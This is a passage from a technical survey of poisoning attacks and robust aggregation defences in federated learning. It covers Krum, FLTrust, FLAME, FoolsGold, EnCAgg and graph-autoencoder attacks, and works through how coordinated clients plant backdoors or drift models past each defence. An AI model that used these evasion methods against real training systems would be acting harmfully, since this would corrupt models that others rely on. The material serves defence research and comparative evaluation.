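They then split the data among 51 clients and compared defences. On CIFAR-10, about 20% of the clients were malicious and shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. Plain averaging lost 28% of its accuracy, the trimmed mean 45%, Bulyan 52% and Krum 66%. These are relative losses, so Krum's final accuracy was about 20% on a task with ten classes. When only 5% of clients were malicious, Krum still lost 33%. On MNIST, with 12 malicious clients and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, averaging again did best and Krum worst.

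Averaging does well because it dilutes the attack. On MNIST, 24% of the clients shifted their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, which moves the average by 0.36 standard deviations. Bulyan's selection step can concentrate the attack, since the 12 attackers can make up almost half of the updates it keeps. Averaging still isn't safe, because, as Baruch and colleagues point out, the attackers could use one client to overwhelm it with a very large update.

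The attack can also plant a backdoor. In one test the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor succeeded 80.7% of the time against the trimmed mean, 84.3% against Bulyan and 95.1% against Krum, compared with 7.3% against plain averaging. Accuracy on clean images fell from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6% under the three defences. Someone training a model for a new task would not know what accuracy to expect and might not notice the drop. In a further MNIST test with a larger shift, the ranking reversed, and the backdoor worked every time against plain averaging.

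These experiments used IID data and networks of at most about a million parameters. They refute the claim that the defences stop any attack by a limited number of clients, but their exact percentages are weak evidence about large models trained on non-IID data.

### Attacks that optimise against the rule

Other researchers soon replaced the fixed shift with a search for the most harmful update that a given rule would accept. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that Krum can select a vector pointing against the true gradient. This is consistent with Krum's theorem, because it can happen only where the accuracy condition fails. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues built attacks for particular rules. Against Krum, the attackers place their other updates close to one harmful update so that Krum is more likely to select it. When 20 of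 100 clients were malicious and knew only their own data, the attacks raised the error rate on MNIST from 0.11 to 0.75 for Krum, from 0.06 to 0.28 for the median, and from 0.06 to 0.14 for the trimmed mean. Krum's error rate was only 0.10 under random noise or flipped labels, so a defence can look sound if its designers test it only on crude attacks.

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) fixes a harmful direction and searches for the longest step along it that satisfies a constraint. Its Min-Max attack works without knowing the server's rule and keeps the malicious update no further from any other update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the ten-update example, the three identical malicious updates are exactly at this limit, √2 from every honest update. The Min-Sum attack limits the total squared distance instead. In a CIFAR-10 test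 where 10 of the 50 clients were malicious and could not see honest updates, the attack of Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy by 11.8 points and that of Baruch and colleagues by 30.0. The new attacks reduced it by 45.6 points when the attackers knew the server's rule and by 44.5 when they did not, so keeping the rule secret offered almost no protection.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence filters updates along the direction of greatest variance, as RandEigen does. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the largest accuracy loss from 36.8 points to 6.1, even against an attack designed to defeat it. Its guarantee also requires IID data.

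### Momentum and centred clipping

All the rules so far judge each round on its own. Karimireddy and colleagues implement their running average as momentum, which each honest client computes from its own gradients and sends to the server:

mₜ = (1 − β) gₜ + β mₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9, each new gradient gets a weight of one tenth, and the weight of older gradients shrinks gradually. Deviations that point in a new, unrelated direction every round shrink to 23% of their original length.

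This is enough for Krum to reject the original attack in the ten-update example. If the benign deviations come from random sampling, their length falls from 1 to 0.23, and a benign update's score falls from 10 to 0.53. A malicious update of g + v still scores 3.16, so Krum no longer picks it. The attackers can get picked again by shortening their shared deviation to below 0.35, whereas without momentum the limit was 1.53. Momentum therefore lowers the limit by the same factor as the noise but doesn't prevent the attack.

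Karimireddy and colleagues also replaced the selection of updates with centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point c, normally the previous round's result. It measures how far each client's vector lies from c, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to exactly τ, and adds the average of the shortened differences to c:

c_new = c + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − c) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − c‖)

The server rejects no one, but a share δ of malicious clients can contribute at most δτ to this step. In the ten-update example, even if the server started from g itself, a radius of 1 would clip nothing, because every deviation has length 1, and the attackers would still move the model by 0.3. With momentum, the server can reduce the radius to 0.23 without clipping the honest clients, which reduces the attackers' contribution to 0.07.

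Centred clipping takes time proportional to the number of clients, whereas Krum compares every pair. Clipping is also compatible with secure aggregation, and it keeps the influence of unusual honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated the last advantage without any attackers, on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. Krum, the median and the geometric median learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75% of the data, while centred clipping also learned the rare classes.

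The tests under attack used a larger network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five clients were malicious in most tests, including the one with A Little Is Enough, and 11 were malicious in the test with the attack from *Fall of Empires*. Momentum improved almost every rule. Centred clipping with momentum gave the best results in nearly all cases and came close to training without an attack. The formal guarantee for clipping is much weaker than these results. It covers at most 10% malicious clients with IID data, and its error bound contains an unoptimised constant of 4,000.

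Researchers disagree about how consistent the older attacks are from round to round. *PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that they coordinate malicious updates only within a round, which limits their effect. This fits attacks that oppose the current direction of training, because they change direction whenever training does. It fits A Little Is Enough less well, since that attack shifts each parameter the same way in every round. Momentum helps most against a constant push and less against an attack whose direction keeps changing, but such an attack also accumulates less drift.

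### Divergence-based adaptive aggregation

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of a more recent method that also corrects updates rather than rejecting them. The basic version, DRAG, is meant for honest clients with non-IID data and pulls their updates towards a running average of past rounds. Attackers could corrupt this average, so in the second version, BR-DRAG, the server computes a reference r in each round by training on a small trusted dataset, by default 3,000 vetted examples.

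The server rescales each update x to the length of r and mixes it with r:

x_new = (1 − λ) (‖r‖ / ‖x‖) x + λ r, where λ = c (1 − cos(x, r))

The experiments with attacks used c = 0.5. With this value, an update that points the same way as r keeps its direction. An update that points the opposite way has λ = 1, so the server replaces it with r, and an attacker that simply reverses its update helps the training.

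Attackers who deviate at right angles to g fare better. If r = g in the ten-update example, all ten updates have the same cosine with r, 0.707, so BR-DRAG corrects them equally. Each becomes 0.75g + 0.60uᵢ, where uᵢ is the client's deviation. The average then moves 0.18 along v for every 0.75 along g, a ratio of 0.24, compared with 0.30 for plain averaging. The correction weakens the attack by a fifth but cannot distinguish the attackers from the honest clients.

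Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 clients, choosing ten at random in each round, and divided the data unevenly. When 30% of clients were malicious and reversed their updates, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust, an earlier defence that also uses trusted data, by 13.4 and 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 at two levels of skew. Under Min-Max and Min-Sum, it was the most stable method tested, while two defences built on the geometric median failed to train effectively. BR-DRAG still converged when 60% of clients were malicious, where no rule that relies on an honest majority can work. The tests at 60% used only noise, reversed updates and flipped labels.

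BR-DRAG's accuracy fell when the trusted dataset was smaller, contained corrupted examples or lacked three of the ten classes, although even without those classes it outperformed FLTrust with complete data. BR-DRAG computes a new reference each round and keeps no record of individual clients, so it lacks the memory that Karimireddy and colleagues relied on. A small sideways push could therefore accumulate over many rounds. Xiao and colleagues did not test A Little Is Enough or compare their method with centred clipping, so their results don't show how much the missing memory matters.

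## FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLAME: three uses of cosine similarity

Krum and most of its successors compare updates by distance. Defences based on cosine similarity compare direction, but they use the similarity scores differently. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients that resemble each other, FLTrust raises the weight of clients that resemble a trusted update, and FLAME keeps the clients that resemble the majority. Malicious clients that send very similar updates therefore lose weight under FoolsGold but can keep their influence under the other two.

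### FoolsGold

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed FoolsGold to stop sybils, which are clients secretly run by a single attacker. They introduced it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* and published a later version as *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020). They reason that sybils send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients' updates differ more because their data differ.

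The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far to get a history Hᵢ, then computes the cosine sᵢⱼ between every two histories. A client's initial weight is

αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

so one close match is enough to reduce it. An honest client may happen to resemble a sybil, so the server first shrinks sᵢⱼ for client i if client j has an even closer match elsewhere. It then divides all the weights by the largest, which leaves at least one client with full weight, and computes

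weight = ln(αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5

limited to the range from 0 to 1. At this last step, the server ignores clients with αᵢ below 0.38 and gives full weight to those above 0.62. Otherwise an attacker could make up for small weights by adding more sybils.

In one round of the ten-update example, the closest match is 0.5 for benign clients and 1 for three identical attackers. After rescaling, the benign clients have α = 1 and the attackers have α = 0, so FoolsGold removes the attack. But if the attackers share only a component a = 0.5 of their deviations, their closest match is 0.625 and their rescaled α is 0.75, so they still get full weight. They can raise a to 0.61 before losing any weight, and the model then moves 0.18 along v for every 1 along g.

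The history can expose such attackers if each honest client keeps deviating in its own way. Suppose the benign deviations repeat every round, as they might with non-IID data, while the attackers fill the rest of their updates with new random directions each round. After 25 rounds, two malicious histories have a cosine of 0.98, while two benign ones still have 0.5. The running average of Karimireddy and colleagues relies on the opposite condition, that honest deviations do not repeat. If honest deviations were random, two benign histories would reach a cosine of 0.96 after 25 rounds, and honest clients would look like sybils too. If attackers instead keep the same private directions every round, the cosine between their histories stays at 0.625.

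Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold mainly on very skewed data. In their MNIST test, each of the ten honest clients held images of a single digit, and the sybils held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With no defence, two sybils were enough to make the model classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold stopped the attack even with 990 sybils, whereas Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than a third of the clients. FoolsGold did worst against a single malicious client, because it detects attackers by the similarity between their updates.

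The FoolsGold paper also tests two ways around the defence. In the first, sybils add noise to their updates that cancels out when the server sums them. This worked when the server compared all parameters, but failed when it compared only the most influential tenth or fewer. In the second, sybils send poison only in rounds when their update histories look different enough. This can succeed, but at the strictest setting the attacker needed at least ten sybils for every honest client opposing the attack.

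FoolsGold's main weakness is that it penalizes honest clients with similar data. Suppose any two honest updates have a cosine of 0.95, and one attacker sends an update at right angles to all of them. The attacker has α = 1 and the honest clients have α = 0.05, so FoolsGold gives every honest client zero weight and uses only the attacker's update.

Experimental evidence on this point is mixed. When Fung and colleagues varied the overlap in clients' data from none to complete, the attack never succeeded against FoolsGold more than 1% of the time. But *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) reports that a backdoor succeeded every time against FoolsGold on CIFAR-10, and that accuracy on clean images was 52.3%, compared with 92.2% without an attack. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the clients' data, although it describes the CIFAR-10 split as IID in one place and non-IID in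 another. The two results are compatible if the sybils in the first test were still more alike than the honest clients, while the attackers in the second were not.

FoolsGold can also require a lot of computation and memory. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* points to its pairwise comparisons and stored vectors. For 1,000 clients that each train 16.8 million parameters, the stored vectors alone would take up about 67 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

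### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that defences fail because the server has no client it can trust. Their server trains on a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples, to produce a reference update r in each round. A client's trust score is its cosine with r, with negative values replaced by zero:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(xᵢ, r))

The server rescales every update to the length of r and averages the results, weighted by trust score:

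x_new = Σᵢ TSᵢ (‖r‖ / ‖xᵢ‖) xᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

FLTrust gives no weight to an update pointing away from r, and it gives a very long update no more influence than a short one in the same direction. The updates that count all have a positive cosine with r, so their average always has a positive component along r, even when most clients are malicious.

The formula does little to limit sideways movement. If r = g in the ten-update example, all ten clients have the same trust score, and the model moves 0.30 along v for every 1 along g, as it would with a plain average. The attackers could raise this only to 0.31 by choosing the best angle to r. With six attackers out of ten, they could raise it to 0.75. FLTrust keeps no record of past rounds, so the drift accumulates.

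Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, five of images and one of smartphone sensor readings, with 20% of the clients malicious. On non-IID CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an error rate of 0.16 without an attack. FLTrust had an error rate of 0.18 without an attack and at most 0.20 under any attack they tried, including one optimised against FLTrust by an attacker who knew every client's update. Attacks designed for the older rules raised the error rate to 0.72 for the trimmed mean, 0.75 for the median and 0.90 for Krum. Backdoors succeeded against FLTrust at most 3% of the time on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust withstood the optimised attack with up to 60% malicious clients.

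FLTrust depends on replacing negative scores with zero. On non-IID MNIST, a version that kept them had an error rate of 0.28 without an attack and at least 0.90 under every attack. The server's 100 trusted examples were also not enough to replace the clients, since a model trained only on those examples had an error rate of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust.

The method fails when the trusted data are unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the server's 100 examples from one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, with these effects on the error rate:

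| Share of trusted examples from one class | No attack | Attack optimised against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An error rate of 0.90 is no better than guessing. At 60%, the dataset looks adequate without an attack, so an operator could easily miss the problem. The formal guarantee does not cover such cases because it assumes the server's data and every client's data come from the same distribution. The guarantee also weakens as the model grows relative to the trusted dataset.

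### FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues start from the view that no filter can catch every backdoored update, because attackers control both the direction and the length of what they send. FLAME therefore filters out only the most conspicuous updates and tries to neutralise the rest. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every two clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, and requires a cluster to contain more than half of the clients. It discards every client outside that cluster.
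3. It takes the median length S of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and shortens any remaining update longer than S to that length.
4. It averages the remaining updates and adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new model, with a standard deviation proportional to S.

Earlier clustering defences split the updates into two groups and rejected the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that coordinated attackers can exploit this if some of them send random vectors while others send backdoored updates. The random vectors form the smaller group, and the backdoored updates end up in the larger group with the honest ones. FLAME avoids this problem by treating every update outside the majority cluster as an outlier, however many separate groups there are.

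FLAME uses cosine distance because it is unaffected by the length of a vector. But its algorithm compares clients' complete models, each of which is the previous global model plus the client's update, so lengthening the update changes the complete model's direction.

The original tests used next-word prediction on Reddit posts, image recognition on CIFAR-10, and detection of attacks in the network traffic of household devices. The attackers used the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues that trains a backdoored model to look normal. Each cell gives the backdoor's success rate followed by ordinary accuracy, both in percent:

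| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| Median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| Clipping and noise only | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

Predicting the next word is hard, so the best accuracy on Reddit was only 22.7% even without an attack. FoolsGold did slightly better than FLAME there, but FLAME had the best results of any defence on the other two tasks. FLAME was less effective against a backdoor aimed at rare inputs, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 42.8% to 4.0% but also lowered ordinary accuracy by five points.

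FLAME's filter is useful mainly because it reduces the noise needed to remove a backdoor. In a device-traffic test with 40 malicious clients out of 100, removing the backdoor with noise alone cut ordinary accuracy to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise removed the backdoor, and ordinary accuracy was 100%.

FLAME's filter discards many honest clients. On the Reddit dataset, every client it kept was honest, but only 22.2% of those it discarded were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues call the 22.2% figure the true positive rate, but that term usually means the share of malicious clients that a defence flags.

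Another test used a malicious group that overlaps the benign cluster. Eighty of 200 clients were malicious, and each mixed a different amount of poisoned data into its training set, so that their updates filled the gap between the two groups. With the filter alone, the backdoor succeeded every time. The filter discarded no malicious clients, and only 33% of the clients it kept were honest. These figures imply that it discarded about 80 of the 120 honest clients, leaving a larger share of attackers than there would have been with no filter.

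When FLAME added clipping and noise, the backdoor's success rate fell to zero, although two thirds of the clients it kept were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues explain that updates close to the benign ones carry a weaker backdoor, which the noise can erase. They also report that another group claimed to bypass FLAME but had implemented only the clustering, and later corrected its paper.

Noise is less likely to help against a steady push. In the ten-update example, all the updates lie within a cosine distance of 0.5 of each other, so the majority cluster contains all ten, and they have the same length, so clipping changes nothing. The model moves 30 along v in 100 rounds, as with a plain average. If the noise along v has standard deviation σ in each round, it adds up to only about 10σ over those rounds, in either direction. Unless honest training counteracts the drift, the noise would have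 to be very large to mask it. The proof that noise removes backdoors covers only linear models, and Nguyen and colleagues rely on experiments for neural networks.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

FLAME's one-sided filter rejects updates that are too far from the rest and accepts any that are unusually close, as those from the A Little Is Enough attack can be. FoolsGold is one-sided in the other direction, since it penalises similarity and lets a lone outlier through. *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023) introduces CosDefense, which also penalises only high similarity. It compares the last layer of each client's update with that of the shared model and removes clients whose cosine similarity is far above average.

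A two-sided test rejects updates that are too similar to each other and updates that are too different from the rest. Fung and colleagues combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum to make one. They tested it on an MNIST model attacked simultaneously by five sybils and a lone client that sent the most harmful vector it could. FoolsGold alone missed the lone client and Multi-Krum alone missed the sybils, but the combination stopped both attacks.

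Attackers can often pass a two-sided test on individual scores by moving to the middle of the accepted range. In the earlier example, honest updates lie at a distance of 1 from their mean and identical malicious updates lie at 0.5, so a two-sided test would catch the malicious updates for being too close. But each attacker can add a private component of length 0.87, at right angles to everything else, which raises its update's distance from the mean to 1. The shared component is still 0.5 long, so the attackers cause the same drift as before.

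Only comparing attackers with each other can still reveal what they share, and even when FoolsGold is combined with Multi-Krum, the thresholds may be too loose. In the ten-update example with a = 0.5, Multi-Krum keeps the seven updates with the lowest scores, which include all three attackers, and FoolsGold gives them full weight. The model then moves 0.21 along v for every 1 along g, compared with 0.15 for a plain average. Stricter thresholds would catch these attackers but also penalise honest clients with similar data.

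### Similarity is not enough

Kasyap and Tripathy (2024) present *Sine*, short for "Similarity is not enough". Earlier attacks often targeted one aggregation rule at a time, but Sine is a general framework that exploits weaknesses in cosine similarity itself. Kasyap and Tripathy report that it increases the impact of poisoning by 20–30% and is persistent enough to stop training from converging.

One such weakness is that a cosine reduces millions of coordinates to a single number. Suppose all parameters in an update have the same magnitude and an attacker reverses the sign of 5% of them. The cosine with the original update is still 0.9, even though the attacker has changed 50,000 parameters in a model with a million. If those parameters matter most for some task, a high score gives little protection.

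Kasyap and Tripathy's own defence, FLTC, compares the direction and size of each coordinate's change with those in a trusted update and combines only the coordinates that pass this check. In their tests, it limited the impact of attacks, including adaptive ones, to 2–4%. Like FLTrust, it depends on the quality of the trusted update.

Other papers have found similar weaknesses. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) presents Faker, an attack that exploits weaknesses in vector length, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, and extends it to backdoors and sybils. *FedSECA* (2024) compared honest and malicious gradients from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Some attacks produced malicious gradients about as long as honest ones but pointing in different directions, and neither cosine similarity nor two standard correlation measures worked consistently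 across attacks. The paper proposes instead measuring how well the signs of the coordinates agree. This would detect the 50,000 reversed parameters, but a sign count also treats them as 5% of the total, however important they are.

### EnCAgg

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) is a clustering defence that tries to catch attacks that imitate honest updates and attackers who alternate between honest and malicious behaviour. It assumes that the server knows at least two clients to be honest. It returns to Euclidean distance but measures it only after looking at all the updates together.

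The server first finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and projects every update onto them. It then groups nearby points, using the distance between two known honest clients to set the threshold for grouping. It keeps the cluster that contains those two clients or, if they belong to none, the cluster closest to them. It also removes members of that cluster that are too far from every known honest client. This prevents attackers from forming a chain in which each update is close to the next but the last is far from any honest one.

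Some honest updates are too isolated to join the cluster. To include them, the server uses a small neural network to generate artificial points around the cluster's edge, then repeats the clustering with these points added. Isolated honest updates can now join through the artificial points. The server then discards those points and averages the original, full-length updates in the cluster.

The projection combines weak evidence much as the eigenvalue test does. In the ten-update example with a = 0.5, the first direction puts all seven benign clients at one position and all three attackers at another, 0.80 away, although no single pair of updates looks nearly as unusual.

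Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset for recommending news articles. On CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, they compared it with FLTrust and with FLGuardian, a recent defence that clusters measurements from each layer of the network. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | No attack | A Little Is Enough, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% malicious | A Little Is Enough, 60% malicious | Min-Max, 60% malicious |
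|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

With 10% malicious clients, EnCAgg's lead over FLGuardian is less than a point. The gap is large at 60% because some clients are known to be honest, which lets EnCAgg pick the right cluster even when it is the smaller one. FLTrust does much worse than in its original tests, which did not include these two attacks. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not report how much trusted data they gave it, so the comparison may be unfair. They did not compare EnCAgg with FLAME or FoolsGold.

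They also designed an attack against EnCAgg itself. The attackers keep their updates close to honest ones in the two directions the server examines and put the harmful part at right angles to both. Accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, evidently on MNIST, where EnCAgg reached 98.6% without an attack. The defence worked well in this test, but its guarantee against this kind of attack is weak, because the proven limit on how far an accepted update can be from an honest one in the full space grows with the number of parameters.

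In the news test with 10% malicious clients, removing the projection from EnCAgg lowered performance by about 0.7 points, and removing the artificial points lowered it by only about 0.1.

The known honest clients serve the same purpose as FLTrust's trusted dataset and can be unrepresentative in the same way. If four honest clients write in a dialect and neither of the known clients does, those four can form a separate group that the server discards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not report how they divided the images among clients, so their results are weak evidence about how often this would happen with non-IID data.

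## Poisoning with graph autoencoders: the first attacks, on image classifiers

The attackers in the previous sections chose their updates with a formula or a search. In 2023, researchers began choosing them with a neural network trained to learn how honest clients' models relate to one another. *Exploring Adversarial Graph Autoencoders to Manipulate Federated Learning* (2023), a conference paper on networks of connected devices, presented the idea in June. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) developed it in full that November in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*. Later attacks on language models build on this work, but the original experiments used small image classifiers.

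### What a graph autoencoder does

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short description and then tries to rebuild the input from it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, applied the idea to graphs. Their encoder gives each node a short list of numbers, computed from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. The decoder uses only these lists to estimate the probability of an edge between nodes i and j:

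Âᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ·zⱼ))

Here zᵢ is the description of node i. Suppose three nodes have the descriptions (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The first two have an inner product of 2, so the decoder gives their edge a probability of 0.88. The first and third have an inner product of −2, so their edge gets a probability of 0.12. Training adjusts the encoder until the rebuilt edges match the real ones as closely as possible.

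Kipf and Welling tested this on networks of scientific papers, where an edge is a citation. They removed some citations, trained on the rest, and checked whether the decoder could tell the removed citations from pairs of papers with no link. On one network, using 16 numbers per paper, it ranked a removed citation above an unlinked pair 91% of the time, or 84% without any information about the papers' content.

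In the variational form, the encoder gives each node a mean and a spread, and training draws the node's description at random from the distribution they define. This form did about as well as the non-variational one on the same network.

### The attack as a constrained problem

The 2023 attack is untargeted. In each round, the attacker looks for a model w_a that solves

maximise F(w_g) subject to ‖w_a − w_g‖ ≤ d_T

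F is the training loss, w_g is the new shared model, including the attacker's contribution, and d_T is a distance small enough to pass the server's screening. Clients here send complete models, but distances between models equal distances between updates because everyone starts the round from the same parameters.

The constraint also limits the damage in each round. Let p be the attacker's share of the total weight and m the average of the honest models, so that w_g = (1 − p)m + p w_a. The attacker can then move the shared model away from m by at most

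p d_T / (1 − p)

With one attacker and five honest clients of equal weight, this is a fifth of d_T. But federated averaging weights clients by the amount of data they report. This attacker has no dataset, and if it claims as much data as all the honest clients together, it can move the model by the full d_T.

The attacker tries to raise the loss F, which depends on the clients' private data. Li, Zheng and colleagues do not explain how an attacker with no data would measure F.

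### What the malicious model keeps and what it changes

The attacker builds a similarity graph from the cosines between clients' models, then uses the graph Fourier transform to separate the models into two parts, much as a sound can be split into frequencies and their volumes. The first part is a set of patterns across the graph, such as a contrast between two groups of clients. The second is the parameter values that go with each pattern, which Li, Zheng and colleagues call data features.

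The graph autoencoder produces a new graph with altered correlations, and the attacker combines these correlations with the original parameter values. Li, Zheng and colleagues reason that the genuine values make the malicious model look honest, while the altered correlations keep the shared model from converging.

Their formulas imply that each malicious model is a weighted sum of the models the attacker started from, with squared weights that add up to 1. Because those models have a large part in common, the weights themselves must also add up to about 1 for the result to stay near the shared model. For three models, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 satisfy both conditions. If the three honest deviations have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, as in the ten-update example, the deviation of the mixture has length √(4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1, so its distance from the honest centre does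 not distinguish it from an honest client.

Such a mixture contains only directions that honest clients already use, so a filter like SpectralKrum has little to detect. The mixture also restricts the attacker. If the weights add up to exactly 1, the malicious model includes all the progress that the honest clients share, and the attacker can use only the differences between them to do harm.

### What the attacker must overhear

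Li, Zheng and colleagues call the attack "data-agnostic" because it needs the other clients' models rather than training examples. The researchers assume that an attacker near the honest devices can pick up some or all of their uploads, because radio signals spread in all directions. The attacker has to collect the uploads, compute its own model and send it before the server closes the round.

The paper presents this as a less constrained attack than earlier ones, but it isn't clear that the attacker benefits from needing other clients' individual updates instead of its own data. A malicious client usually has some data, and the attackers in A Little Is Enough used theirs to estimate honest updates without seeing any. Access to other clients' updates is a much stronger assumption. Li, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that encryption can prevent eavesdropping "to some extent", but cite published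 attacks on internet encryption protocols as evidence that an attacker might get around it.

The attack depends on this access. As the number of overheard clients rose from 3 to 25, average accuracy fell by 13.6% on MNIST, 11.2% on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 16.4% on CIFAR-10.

### The 2023 experiments

Li, Zheng and colleagues trained support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate classes with a flat boundary. They used 5 to 25 honest clients and, in most tests, one or two attackers. Under attack, the shared model's accuracy fluctuated around 82% on MNIST, 81% on FashionMNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. They report that accuracy quickly reached 96% without an attack but do not say on which dataset, so the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is unknown.

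The number of classes is also unclear. All three datasets have ten, but the paper uses the two-class version of the loss function, and its MNIST illustration distinguishes only 0s from 6s. An accuracy of 25% would be better than random guessing with ten classes but worse with two, where guessing is right half the time.

The effect varied between clients. With five honest clients on MNIST, the accuracy of one client's model fell from 75% to 55% and another's from 92% to 59%. A simpler attack that sends models from a fake client reduced accuracy from 91% to 80%. On FashionMNIST, two clients' models lost 37% and 24% in accuracy, while two others may have improved slightly. When the number of attackers stayed at two, adding honest clients gradually restored accuracy.

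Li, Zheng and colleagues state in their abstract that existing defences fail to detect the attack, but they did not run any of those defences. They plotted the Euclidean distance between each client's model and the shared model, and found that the attacker's model was closer than the honest clients' models. The attacker's model would therefore pass a test that rejects only distant models. The plot gives little evidence of how the attack would fare against Krum, which they name as a defence to evade, because Krum compares clients' models with each other.

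A small distance is also easy to achieve. An attacker could send the average of the honest models, which would be even closer but do no harm. In the ten-update example, three identical attackers that use no graph are 0.75 from the plain average, while honest clients are 0.98 from it. A two-sided test, which flags unusually small distances as well as large ones, might have caught the 2023 attacker.

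When Li, Zheng and colleagues replaced the graph autoencoder with an ordinary variational autoencoder, which ignores relations between clients, the malicious model lay much further from the shared model than the honest ones did. They attribute this to the missing graph structure, though the evidence is a single test on MNIST with five devices.

### The convergence claim

Li, Zheng and colleagues also claim a rigorous proof that training under attack converges to an inferior model. Their theorem gives an upper bound on how far the loss can remain above its minimum. As the number of rounds grows, the bound approaches

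(D_a / D) F_max

where D_a is the amount of data the attacker claims, D is the total, and F_max is the highest loss that the attacker's model can have within the distance limit. For one attacker and five honest clients of equal weight, this is a sixth of F_max.

The paper gives a different limit, 2 D_a L_c d_T / (D − D_a), where L_c is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with distance. This limit does not follow from the theorem. It is exactly twice the largest change in loss that the attacker can cause in one round, given the limit on movement derived above, and it does not account for movement that accumulates over many rounds.

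Two steps in the proof also use inequalities in the wrong direction. One assumes that the average of a squared quantity is at most the square of its average, but for a quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average of the square is 2 and the square of the average is 1. The other substitutes an upper limit on the size of the gradient into an expression with a minus sign, which requires a lower limit.

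Even a correct version would not show that the attack works, because an upper bound only limits the damage, and a harmless client satisfies it too. The case for the attack therefore depends on the experiments.

### The variational version

*Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, April 2024) presented a successor called VGAE-MP. It uses the variational autoencoder and the same distance constraint, but replaces the similarity graph with a parameter graph, built from the cosines between parameters' values across the overheard clients. The attack again keeps the feature content of the honest models and alters correlations, this time among parameters.

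VGAE-MP also limits which overheard models the attacker learns from, because the server may discard models that differ from the rest. The paper's rule selects models to minimise their total distance from their average. Taken literally, it would select no models, since that makes the total zero.

It is unclear how much either attack is supposed to distort the correlations, because both papers describe keeping them and manipulating them. Both also use "reconstruction loss" for an expression that measures how accurately the decoder rebuilds the graph, which Kipf and Welling maximise. As written, the 2023 attack rewards an inaccurate graph because it subtracts this expression from its objective, while the 2024 attack maximises the expression and so rewards an accurate graph.

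According to Li, Yuan and colleagues, the attack still works, though less well, if the attacker overhears only one honest model. But with one model, each parameter has a single value, and the cosine between two single numbers is always 1 or −1, so the graph would record only whether two parameters have the same sign.

The experiments used the same three datasets and the same kind of classifier, with 5 to 30 honest clients and up to five attackers in most settings. The graph covered only 100 to 300 parameters. A full graph of the 16.8 million parameters in a typical LoRA update would have about 280 trillion entries.

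The accuracy of five honest clients on FashionMNIST settled at 80% with 100 parameters in the graph, but kept fluctuating between 50% and 80% with 300. Yet Li, Yuan and colleagues write that the attack does not considerably reduce the shared model's accuracy, and explain that a large drop could give the attacker away. Their optimisation problem does not limit the drop in accuracy, so the attack's design does not support this explanation.

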